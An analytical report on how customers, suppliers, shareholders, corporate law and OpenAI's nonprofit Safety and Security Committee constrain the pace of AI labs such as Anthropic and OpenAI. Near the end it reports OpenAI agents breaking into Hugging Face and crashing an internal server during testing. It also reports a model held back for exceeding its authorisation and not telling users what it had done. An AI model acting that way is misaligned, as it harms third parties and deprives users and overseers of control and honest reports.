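Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none provided more than 10 percent. Muppidi and Hirsch noted that many customers have no long-term contract and could reduce or cancel their spending at any time. Usage fees made up 79 percent of revenue, so most customers can send their work to another lab's model without cancelling anything.

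Businesses that buy from Anthropic or OpenAI have an obvious alternative in the other company. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic receives 55 percent of what businesses spend on language models through APIs, which connect their own programs to a model. It estimated that Anthropic and OpenAI together receive 86 percent.

Anthropic may have felt this pressure mildly in the summer of 2026. Its quarterly revenue growth fell from 144 percent to 47 percent, which thezvi attributed to a period when its models compared poorly with rivals'. Understanding AI raised another possibility, that demand for its products was nearing saturation. Anthropic was also short of computing capacity, which limited what it could sell. The episode is consistent with the view that customers punish a lab for falling behind, but doesn't prove it.

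Customers can also push labs towards caution. Lucas Wyland Walter, co-founder of the tax software company CoinLedger, told Observer that responsible development is commercially valuable because unreliable or unsafe results can be very costly for businesses. This gives labs a good reason to test a product before selling it, but a weaker reason to delay a model whose dangers would fall on people other than the customer.

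Anthropic's suppliers are harder to classify, because several of them are also investors. In November 2025 Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, while Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia pledged to invest up to $15 billion in the company (Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity*). Part of the suppliers' investment could return to them as sales. At the listing a year later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD, TSMC and Google's parent Alphabet together bought another $26 billion of shares. Amazon and Google each hold a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price.

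Anthropic warned in the draft prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its investors, customers, cloud providers, distributors and competitors at once, and that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. They might not all want Anthropic to move quickly. If Anthropic paused its sales, Google would still collect its minimum payments. Google's stake in Anthropic might lose value, but its Gemini models could win some of Anthropic's customers.

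Broadcom has a simpler reason to want Anthropic's revenue to keep rising. In October 2026 a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom must cover part of the lenders' losses, up to about $43 billion.

Suppliers have the most influence when a lab wants something new from them. Anthropic has contracts for the capacity it has already ordered, but demand has consistently exceeded what it could serve, so it will need to negotiate for more capacity.

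### What a pause would cost Anthropic

The cost of a pause depends heavily on what the lab stops doing. A pause in training doesn't interrupt current revenue, because existing models stay on sale. According to Tom's Hardware, serving customers accounted for less than a third of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026, and most of the rest went on training, research and internal use. Anthropic treats all this capacity as a single pool. If it stopped training, it could probably use some of the idle chips to serve customers who are waiting for capacity, and buy less of the expensive short-term computing on which it recently spent $5 billion. Its revenue might even rise for a few months, but it would lose business later if rivals released better models in the meantime.

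A pause in sales would cut off usage fees immediately, although fixed subscriptions would continue until people cancelled them. The calculation below, which is not a forecast, uses reported figures to work out how long Anthropic could last if it withdrew its most capable models, kept selling older ones and lost half its revenue.

Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It then raised $79 billion by selling about 956 million shares at $83 each, and another $26 billion by selling shares to the suppliers. The total is about $237 billion, before fees and excluding the extra shares that the underwriters later bought.

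Anthropic's operating costs in the third quarter were about $17.5 billion, the sum of its revenue and its operating loss. Computing cost $9.8 billion, or 58 percent of revenue, and everything else cost $7.7 billion. The $70.7 billion due within twelve months should replace the current computing bill in this calculation, not be added to it, because some of it pays for capacity that Anthropic already uses and would be counted twice.

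| One year at half the third-quarter revenue | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Costs other than computing | 31 |
| Computing payments due | 71 |
| Revenue | 34 |
| Shortfall | 68 |

At that rate the money would last three and a half years. But computing payments rise to an average of $117 billion a year from October 2027, which would increase the annual shortfall to $114 billion, and Anthropic would run out of money after about two and a half years in total. With no revenue, the money would last a little under two years.

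Anthropic's cash could last longer than this estimate, because some of the costs are share awards and other charges that use no cash, and because the company could end the SpaceXAI contract. It could also run out sooner, because the computing bill may exceed the contractual minimums and lenders would be unlikely to wait two years before acting. Still, a pause of three or six months would not come close to using up its cash.

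Shareholders would lose about $110 billion if the share price fell 10 percent, since the shares outstanding were worth about $1.1 trillion at $83 each. Halving revenue would lose Anthropic $8.5 billion in sales a quarter, so it would take 13 quarters for the lost sales to match the shareholders' loss. Lost sales would reduce Anthropic's cash, but a lower share price hurts the company only when it sells new shares or pays staff with them.

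Share prices also move for many other reasons. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and at $81.91 three trading days later, a fall of almost 16 percent, though there had been no pause. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling* attributed the fall to a wider selloff in technology shares and the number of new shares on the market. Halving Anthropic's revenue for a quarter would cost it sales worth less than 1 percent of its market value. A pause would lower the share price by 10 percent only if investors concluded that Anthropic would remain smaller or less profitable for years. That is quite possible, since the shares traded at about 40 times the previous year's sales and most of their value depended on future growth.

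### Which channel binds first?

If Anthropic paused sales, customers would probably be the first to force it to reconsider. They can take their work to OpenAI without waiting for a contract to end, and some might not come back. The value of staff shares could fall the same day, but most staff can sell only in stages, and a lower price does not oblige them to leave. New investors have little influence over a company with $237 billion, at least for the next year or two.

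A training pause gives a lab's customers no immediate reason to leave. Losing them becomes a risk only when a rival offers something clearly better, so how long the pause can last depends on what other labs do. Competitive pressure therefore constrains the lab before shareholder pressure does.

Compute commitments take longer to affect a lab's decisions but are much harder to get out of. If Anthropic's directors consider a long pause in 2028, the company will be paying for capacity it ordered in 2026, when it expected to keep growing. OpenAI announced obligations on a similar scale earlier, and until it publishes its accounts, outsiders can't tell whether it has as much cash in reserve as Anthropic.

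## Can shareholders force an AI company to go faster?

Shareholders elect a lab's directors and can sue them, which gives them a legal claim that customers and suppliers lack when they push a lab to hurry. But these rights give shareholders little control over pace, because courts rarely interfere with a decision to wait, and at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX the founders hold most of the votes.

### What directors owe shareholders

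OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law determines what their directors owe and to whom. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must act with care and loyalty, and courts expect them to promote the company's value for its shareholders. The business judgment rule still leaves directors a great deal of freedom, including over how quickly to release profitable products. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains that under this rule, courts do not second-guess business decisions that directors made with care and without conflicts of interest.

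Suppose the board of an ordinary company postpones a profitable model for six months. The directors have read the test results, taken advice and concluded that a dangerous release could bring lawsuits, angry customers or stricter regulation. A shareholder who sued would have to show that the directors were careless or conflicted, or that their decision was irrational, because showing that the delay lost money would not be enough.

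eBay v. Newmark, which Delaware's Court of Chancery decided in 2010, shows the rule's limits. The classified advertising site craigslist charged for very few of its listings, and its two controlling shareholders, Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, did not want to earn more. eBay owned about 28 percent of the company and had launched a competing site. The two men adopted a "poison pill", a plan that would dilute the stake of any shareholder who bought too many shares, and defended it as a way to preserve craigslist's culture of public service after their deaths. The court struck the plan down, holding that directors of a for-profit company could not justify such a plan by a policy of deliberately not maximising the company's value for shareholders.

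Yet the court did not order craigslist to charge for more listings. The case is a danger mainly to directors who openly reject profit as a goal and block shareholders who disagree. A lab can usually avoid that danger by giving a commercial reason for its caution, such as the harm a serious accident would do to its business. Directors have less freedom when they sell control of a company, because Delaware courts then expect them to seek the best price.

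### What a public benefit corporation changes

OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. Delaware's statute requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Directors can therefore say openly that they are giving up profit for safety, which largely removes the difficulty in eBay v. Newmark.

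The public benefit corporation statute does not tell directors how much profit to give up. The business judgment rule also protects the balance they choose, so it can protect a board whether it releases a model early or holds it back. Some scholars consider the form nearly redundant because directors of an ordinary company already have most of this freedom.

The rules on who may sue further weaken the form as a protection for the public. Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance these interests, and they must own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, about 24,100 shares would be enough. Before the listing, an investor would have needed 2 percent, worth about $22 billion at the same price.

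A rich person who worried about AI could now buy enough Anthropic shares to sue, but the court would still be inclined to defer to the directors. Someone harmed by a model has no right to enforce the company's purpose, though they may still be able to claim for their injury. Most people who can sue to enforce it are investors, who have little reason to complain that a company is making money too quickly. A state attorney general can enforce a charity's purpose, but no public official has an equivalent role for an ordinary public benefit corporation. OpenAI has accepted additional conditions from two attorneys general.

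### Who holds the votes?

Shareholders who cannot win in court could still replace the directors if they have enough votes. At Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, the other shareholders cannot outvote the two founders. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, put the combined voting power of Larry Page and Sergey Brin at 52.7 percent. Their Class B shares carry ten votes each, while Class A shares carry one and the Class C shares that Alphabet gives its staff carry none. Class B makes up 6.9 percent of all shares but has 58.9 percent of the votes.

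SpaceX, which bought Musk's lab xAI in February 2026, is even more firmly under its founder's control. Shortly before its stock market listing in June 2026, the company said in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it expected Musk to hold about 82 percent of the votes after the listing.

| Company | Largest holders of votes | Can other shareholders replace the board? |
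|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Page, 27.4%; Brin, 25.3% | Not if the founders vote together |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, about 61% in 2025 | No |
| SpaceX | Musk, about 82% | No |
| Microsoft | No controlling holder; one vote per share | Yes |

Musk's Class B shares also let him elect a majority of SpaceX's directors. Only Class B shareholders can remove him as chief executive or chairman, a provision that Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk called "not common", according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. Boards normally keep the formal authority to dismiss a chief executive, which OpenAI's directors used against Altman.

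Suing is also harder at SpaceX, which moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. According to Fortune (2026), a shareholder with less than 3 percent of its shares cannot bring a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf. Particle News' *SpaceX IPO filing locks in Musk's control and curbs shareholder rights*, which summarises a Reuters report, adds that the bylaws bar class actions and send disputes to private arbitration.

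Microsoft is the exception because its largest shareholders are fund managers with less than a tenth of the votes each. An investor who wanted faster or slower work on AI could nominate rival directors and try to persuade other shareholders to vote for them. Anthropic's listing did not give new shareholders comparable power. Its seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on certain matters, and a separate trust can elect most of the board, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL.

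Founder control protects a chief executive from shareholders who want the company to go faster, but it gives him no reason to go slowly. If Musk wanted xAI to train a model faster than its safety staff advised, SpaceX's other shareholders could not outvote him.

### Pressure through the share price

Shareholders without enough votes can still refuse to buy new shares or sell the ones they have, which may lower the share price. Founders can withstand a lower price for a long time. Mint's *Meta shares jump 4% as Facebook parent settles major teen addiction lawsuit* (2026) reports that Meta's shares dropped from a record $796 to below $520 at one point. Zuckerberg's job did not depend on this fall of about 35 percent.

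The executives who work for such founders have more to lose. Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, received performance shares in March 2026 with a target value of $126 million. The number he gets depends on Alphabet's total shareholder return, meaning the change in its share price plus dividends. Four other senior executives have similar awards, which can pay from nothing to twice their target.

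For those four, Alphabet ranks its return against those of the other companies in the S&P 100, an index of large American businesses. The plan is meant to align executives with shareholders, but it also gives them a reason to care about competitors. If Google stopped releasing models and its rivals did not, Alphabet would probably fall in the ranking and its executives would receive fewer shares. They might lose fewer shares in an industry-wide slowdown, which would lower the returns of several companies in the index at once.

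Investors can punish a company that seems to be falling behind in AI. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* gives the example of Samsung, which lost more than $120 billion in market value as investors worried about its position. But Samsung's problem was largely its memory chips, so the example is weak evidence of how investors would treat a lab that delayed a model for safety.

Investors who provide new capital have more influence when a company cannot pay for its plans from its own earnings. Alphabet's operations brought in $164.7 billion in 2025, well above the $91.4 billion it spent on data centres and other capital projects. But that spending had risen 74 percent in a year, and in June 2026 the company offered two series of depositary shares, each worth $8.375 billion (Alphabet, 2026; Alphabet, 2026). Alphabet could manage without this $16.75 billion more easily than most labs could,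 so the sale gave investors little leverage over it.

### How amoral drift works

If shareholders have so little formal power, it is unclear why companies with a social purpose would abandon that purpose. In 2017, Hart and Zingales proposed an explanation they called amoral drift. In their example, a founder takes a "clean" company public, and its shareholders care about the harm a "dirty" one would do. A bidder then offers to buy everyone's shares at a higher price, which he can afford because he plans to make the company dirty and more profitable.

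Each shareholder weighs the extra money against the harm, but feels responsible for the harm only to the extent that her own decision affects the outcome. In an invented example, the bidder offers $10 a share above the market price, and one shareholder would give up $50 a share to prevent the harm if the choice were hers alone. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that her shares decide the bid, the expected value of refusing is half a cent a share, so she sells. Thousands of others reason the same way, and the bid succeeds even if most of them would have rejected it had they decided together.

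A board that foresees such a bid will make the company dirty before a bidder does, so that no bidder can promise shareholders much more. Hart and Zingales thought the drift would happen even without a bidder, because directors believe the law obliges them to maximise shareholder value. Directors exaggerate this duty, as the business judgment rule shows, but their belief can still guide their behaviour.

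To keep a company from drifting from its purpose, Hart and Zingales suggested writing that purpose into the charter, giving some shares extra votes or installing a board like a charitable foundation's. OpenAI's original structure was close to the last. When a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI in February 2025, Altman rejected it at once, and the group had no crowd of small shareholders to appeal to. On Hart and Zingales's account, OpenAI should have been fairly safe from drift.

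*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that profit-seekers gained control in another way. A young lab needs scarce researchers and a huge amount of computing power, but it has too little revenue to pay cash for them, and banks are reluctant to lend to it. So it pays partly in shares or rights to future profits. Researchers who earned only a salary would want a stable employer, and suppliers who were only owed money would want a reliable customer, but once they own a stake, both can gain enormously if a risky strategy succeeds.

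Employees who hold shares can also put pressure on a lab by threatening to leave, as most of OpenAI's staff did in 2023 after the board fired Sam Altman. Researchers who doubt the warnings about AI may choose labs that pay more and impose fewer rules, and investors with the same doubts may fund those labs. Over time, the people who value profit most can end up with the largest stakes and be able to do the most damage by leaving.

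The theory explains how the OpenAI board could lose the fight over Sam Altman's dismissal in November 2023 despite having the legal right to dismiss him, but the chapter's account of what happened is openly speculative. The board's poor handling of the dismissal is a serious competing explanation. The theory also predicts a gradual change in a company's purpose, which a five-day crisis cannot demonstrate. Finally, it assumes that the lab is short of cash, but Anthropic no longer is and still pays its researchers partly in shares.

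The chapter considers ways to give staff and investors a financial reason to be cautious. A lab could award more shares if it met safety goals and fewer if accidents occurred. But safety is hard to measure, the directors setting the goals might have drifted from the mission, and awards that vest in three years would not discourage a risk that appears in ten. Another possibility is "FLY paper", low-interest debt that converts into shares and dilutes existing shareholders if the founders abandon their mission. Few investors may want debt that pays less in exchange for a social purpose. Anthropic's notes with Broadcom do nearly the opposite of FLY paper, penalising the company for missing revenue targets.

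### Is corporate governance enough?

Shortly after Altman's return, the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita applied amoral drift to AI companies in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), which drew five lessons and a "dire warning" from the affair. According to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), two of the lessons are that a company serious about its social purpose must constrain both its investors and its executives, and that even a creative structure will struggle to contain the profit motive.

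The warning follows from the size of the possible harm. A governance structure that prevents most bad decisions may be acceptable when mistakes are recoverable, but it is much less reassuring when a single failure could be catastrophic. Tallarita thought good governance could help during a transition, but he compared catastrophic AI risk to nuclear proliferation and biological hazards, for which societies do not rely on ordinary legal controls.

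The former Delaware chief justice Leo Strine also stresses outside regulation. Strine (2025) considers how companies might adapt their governance to AI but warns against letting corporations undermine the rules that bind them. This makes shareholder pressure also a political problem, because a company that cannot ignore a safety law may still spend money to weaken it.

*The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (Gadinis, 2026) gives company law a larger role and argues that corporate governance already regulates AI. It notes that Musk and Altman fought over OpenAI's future in terms of charitable purpose, fiduciary duty and corporate control, and did not take their case to Congress. But the trial ended without a ruling on whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose, which supports Tallarita's view.

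Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, also of Harvard Law School, worry about nearly the opposite danger, that unelected directors can override the shareholders who pay for a company's social mission. Their paper, summarised in Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026), compares the two labs with the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. At all three, investors supplied capital without getting the final say over how managers balanced profit against a social mission.

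Directors who are free to put humanity's interests ahead of shareholders' can misuse that freedom, and investors cannot easily test whether a stated concern for humanity is sincere. But OpenAI's board had this freedom in November 2023, and its decision to remove Sam Altman still did not last. Anthropic's investors knew how little control they would have and bought its shares anyway. They may have trusted the people overseeing the company, or expected customers and rivals to keep it pursuing profit without shareholder pressure.

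### When shareholders ask for caution

Shareholders do not always want a company to move faster. If Hart and Zingales are right that many of them care about more than profit, this should be visible at annual meetings, where they can vote on social questions without having to turn down a bidder's money. At Alphabet's meeting in June 2026, shareholders put forward ten proposals, four of them explicitly about AI. The board opposed all ten, and none passed.

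The table shows the results for the AI proposals and an estimate, from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, of what the results would have been without the ten-vote Class B shares.

| Proposal | Support | Estimated support without Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Report on oversight of data used to train AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Report on risks from AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Add AI oversight to the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |
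| Report on water use in AI development | 1.5% | 4.6% |

The estimate assumes that every Class B share voted with the board. If any did not, support among the other shareholders was lower than the table shows. Most of the other shareholders who voted therefore opposed the proposals too, so the founders' votes do not explain these defeats. The same shareholders did want more voting power, since an estimated 96 percent of their votes supported giving every share an equal vote.

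In these proposals, shareholders asked only for reports or clearer oversight, not for Google to delay a model or stop training one. Alphabet created a risk and compliance committee in October 2025 and later cited it when opposing the proposal on the audit committee. Shareholders' requests may have encouraged that change, but the new committee met only once in 2025.

Meta's experience with child safety shows that state lawsuits can succeed where shareholders fail. In August 2026, Meta settled a case brought by a coalition of US states, after what Reuters described as years of resisting activist shareholders. The states had accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children and hiding the risks, which Meta denied. CNA's *Meta reaches US$16.68 billion settlement over social media harms to children* (2026) put the cost at $16.68 billion, while other reports gave a maximum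 of $17 billion or $18 billion over ten years.

Meta agreed to a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a nighttime block and an independent auditor who can communicate with the attorneys general, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Its shares rose 4 percent that day. Spread over ten years, each year's payment is less than 1 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue, and the settlement removed the risk of a worse verdict. Investors can evidently welcome caution when it removes a larger threat to profits.

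Some of that caution posed little threat to Meta's business. Meta had earlier tested hiding "like" counts, one of the measures it accepted, and found that this would reduce its daily users by only about 0.09 percent, according to CNA's *Meta settlement falls short on teen mental health protections, whistleblower says*. Arturo Bejar, a former Meta safety engineer who testified for the states, said the agreement could simply codify "safety theater". The time limits look likely to hurt Meta's business more, because they directly reduce how long young people use the apps.

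The terms also depend on Meta's rivals. If YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar restrictions, the default limit falls from two hours to one and Meta pays more. Zuckerberg's votes could protect Meta from its shareholders, but not from the states or from losing teenagers to another app.

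## Can OpenAI's nonprofit still stop a release?

OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, can still stop a release, and agreements with two states protect its power to do so. It acts through its Safety and Security Committee, whose chair has testified that the committee formally asked for a delay twice and met no resistance. His testimony suggests that the committee can delay a release when the company is willing to wait. Whether it could stop a release over the company's objections is less clear, because most of the people who run the Foundation also sit on the company's board.

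### How the nonprofit kept control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would become a minority shareholder with its own staff and charitable projects in health care, education and science.

OpenAI could not do this freely, because state attorneys general protect charities' assets. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, had opened a review that October and hired her own financial adviser. Rob Bonta of California, where OpenAI is based, was also reviewing the plan. Former employees and advocacy groups urged both to intervene. One of the most persistent groups, Not For Private Gain, published an open letter in April 2025. The coalition includes legal advocates and a former OpenAI employee.

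In May OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control but confirmed that it would remove the caps on investors' returns. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the concession to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Jennings has an obvious interest in taking credit, but the account is believable because she and Bonta could take OpenAI to court.

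The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025. The table follows the comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Ran the company | A minority shareholder's votes | Appoints directors and approves safety and security decisions |
| Mission or profit | Mission first | At best, directors balance the two | Mission alone on safety and security |
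| Nonprofit's stake | About 2 percent, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26 percent, or about $130 billion, plus a warrant |

Microsoft received roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors received 47 percent. The Foundation's warrant entitles it to an undisclosed number of extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards the nonprofit for speed. But a tenfold rise would value OpenAI at about $5 trillion, so no single release is likely to determine whether the Foundation gets the extra shares.

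The Foundation's ordinary shares are a stronger incentive. They were worth roughly $190 billion after OpenAI's fundraising in March 2026, so a 10 percent fall in OpenAI's value would cost the Foundation about $19 billion. That is about 19 times what it planned to give away over the following year (WTOP News, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, 2026).

The nonprofit also lost the power to decide not to sell artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can) at all. It had that power because Microsoft's old licence did not cover AGI. Under the new terms Microsoft's rights do cover AGI, and the nonprofit has only its general powers over directors and safety.

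### What the attorneys general required

California Attorney General Bonta's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the conditions on which he agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring. Delaware's conditions are nearly the same.

Class N shares give the nonprofit's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the power to remove them. The company also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission or sell itself. This protection lasts only while the nonprofit holds the shares, and the memorandum lets the nonprofit's own board decide whether to give them up. The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a material reduction in its rights. The notice gives the attorney general time to go to court, but not the power to veto the decision.

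The company's directors balance profit against the mission on most questions, as in any public benefit corporation. But on safety and security they must consider only the mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". The Foundation is also a stockholder, so the directors can't consider the value of its $190 billion stake either.

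A director who voted to release an unsafe model because investors would profit would break this rule. But a director might sincerely believe that the revenue would pay for safety research, or that a less careful rival would take the lead if OpenAI waited. The rule allows both arguments because they are about the mission. It therefore protects much better against shareholder pressure than against competitive pressure.

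The Safety and Security Committee began as an advisory body. When OpenAI (2024) created it in May of that year, its task was to make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was a member. A board resolution that September gave it authority over the company's safety practices, and by 2026 it consisted only of part-time directors, so Altman was no longer on it. The memorandum keeps the committee inside the nonprofit and strengthens its position in several ways:

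- The company must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security.
- The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- Its chair must stay off the company's board but may attend all the board's meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

The chair is Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University.

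The memorandum mentions halting releases but not halting training. The committee oversees model development as well as deployment, so its power to require safeguards may well extend to training runs, but the text doesn't make this clear. This matters because a model can do harm before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them.

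Not For Private Gain (2026) also points out that OpenAI has not published the September 2024 resolution or the contract, or explained what it counts as "safety and security". Outsiders therefore cannot tell exactly which decisions need the committee's approval.

### If the committee objects to a profitable model

Suppose OpenAI finishes a model that its executives expect to earn billions of dollars. The model meets the company's risk thresholds, but the committee thinks it hides too much of its work from users and orders OpenAI to hold it back.

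On paper, the committee makes the decision, and the lost revenue is not a reason to change it. The company's board could ask the committee to reconsider, but it would have to base its argument on the mission, and the contract should stop the company from releasing the model without approval.

The executives' best chance would be to persuade the nonprofit's board, which appoints the committee. In September 2026 that board had eleven members, nine of whom also sat on the company's board. A board can normally replace the members of its committees. The memorandum requires notice to the attorney general of any material change in the committee's authority, but not of a change in its members. The nine could hear the case for release as directors of the company and then, as directors of the nonprofit, appoint committee members more likely to allow it. They would breach their duty to the mission if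 they did this for money, but their motive would be hard to prove.

Shareholders would have much less influence. They can remove directors of the company with a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the directors in any twelve months. When the restructuring closed, removing a director against the Foundation's vote would have required about 90 percent of the other shares, assuming one vote per share. That was impossible without Microsoft. The nonprofit would still choose the replacements, and shareholders have no vote on the nonprofit's own board members.

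If the company released the model anyway, the Foundation could enforce its contract, but the same overlapping board would decide whether to sue. The attorneys general do not depend on that board. California can take a dispute under the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and Delaware's attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, all of humanity. But the memorandum sets no penalty for a breach, and OpenAI doesn't have to notify either office before a release. The company's senior staff meet California's officials only once a quarter, so millions of people could be using the model before the next meeting.

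A release against the committee's orders would be a clear breach. An attorney general would find it much harder to act against a committee that gave in quietly or never objected, because that would mean overcoming the courts' usual deference to directors and showing that the committee's members had put something else ahead of the mission. Not For Private Gain has urged the attorneys general to require written records of the committee's reasons at the time of each important decision. This would help because there would otherwise be little evidence of what the members had considered.

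This power is much narrower than the old board's, but it may be easier to use. Staff would lose less from a delayed launch than from the dismissal that set off the 2023 revolt, so few would be likely to resign over a delay. They might react more strongly to a long series of delays that lowered the value of their shares.

### Evidence that the committee has used its power

The best evidence is Kolter's testimony in May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that many other times its requests for more information before a final review had caused a delay. He also said the company had not pushed back.

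Kolter described specific uses of the power under oath, so the committee is evidently more than a formality. But Not For Private Gain, which quotes him from the transcript, notes that details of when and why the committee used the power are missing. The delays may have been short, and some may predate the restructuring, since the committee already had the authority. Delays that the company agreed to also reveal little about what would happen if it refused.

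The committee's role in decisions about OpenAI's newest models is harder to trace. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, with stronger safeguards. TechCrunch, as relayed in Ukrainian by Sizov (2026), reported that the committee has the final say on such releases, but did not report what it had decided about this one. Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent security incidents, and OpenAI did not respond when TechCrunch asked for his view of the company's approach to safety.

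Later that month OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the executive who heads OpenAI's safety systems, said publicly that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. That report does not mention the committee, which may have ordered the decision, approved it or only heard about it. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gave OpenAI credit for a "seemingly unilateral" decision but argued that a private company should not make it.

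Neither case is known to have tested the committee's veto. The executives publicly defended the GPT-6.1 delay, so the committee had no visible opposition to overrule.

### A critical assessment

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain, a determined critic, checked OpenAI's record against 20 commitments. It rated OpenAI compliant on five, presumed compliant on eight and potentially noncompliant on three. It rated one commitment as only partly met, two as not yet due and one as too uncertain to judge. Not For Private Gain found no definite breach, but much of the information that might reveal one is not public.

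The most serious of the three possible breaches concerns the rule that directors consider only the mission. The coalition's evidence is the Hugging Face attack. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed the tests three days later. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation, but it has not said whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings.

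This is good evidence of poor judgment but weaker evidence of a breach, because the rule forbids directors from weighing profit in safety decisions, and employees can misjudge a risk without thinking about money. A stronger case would show that the directors knew about the risk and made their decision on commercial grounds.

The coalition also criticises the standards that OpenAI sets itself. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that says when a model is safe to release, dates from April 2025. OpenAI promised to update it before any model reached the Critical level, but gave Astra that rating before doing so. In August it said it would update the policy and slow some training in the meantime. In May it had published a second, narrower policy to comply with California's AI safety law, which allows penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. The state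 can therefore fine OpenAI for breaking this weaker policy, but enforcement of the stronger Preparedness Framework depends more on the committee.

The committee may not have enough staff to do this work. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff to support its oversight of the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His testimony is hard to reconcile with the memorandum, which makes the nonprofit responsible for checking the company's safety decisions.

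But if the committee is short of staff, the nonprofit's board has the authority to get more from the company. The company must supply the people and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, without charge, and if the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable.

A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the board itself decides who qualifies. Not For Private Gain counted six of the Foundation's ten directors at the time as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Two of them, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July 2026 and run companies that buy OpenAI's products. Such ties give several of the people who might have to support an unpopular delay business reasons to prefer a release, though they don't make a director dishonest.

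### The second outside director

When the coalition published its assessment, Kolter was still the only Foundation director outside the company's board. The attorneys general had required a second by late October 2026. On 9 September Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee. The OpenAI Foundation said he would be only a non-voting observer on the company's board. Its announcement doesn't mention the assessment, but the appointment addresses one of the coalition's complaints.

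Christiano's appointment appears to meet the condition, if he and Kolter were both still in place at the deadline. Delaware required only two directors outside the company's board. California's memorandum requires "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the committee's chair. The condition was surely meant to reduce the overlap between the boards, so a newcomer should count. It would be a strained reading to limit "current" to people already on the board in October 2025.

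Christiano's presence on the committee may matter more than the formal requirement. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, until 2021. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three, and stressed that these estimates were subjective. He thought neither OpenAI nor the industry in general was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he included slowing development among the steps companies could take.

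Roose expected that cautious people might return to OpenAI's board with less power than before. Christiano is a clear example. He cannot shut down the company or fire its chief executive on his own, but he is on a committee that can hold back a model.

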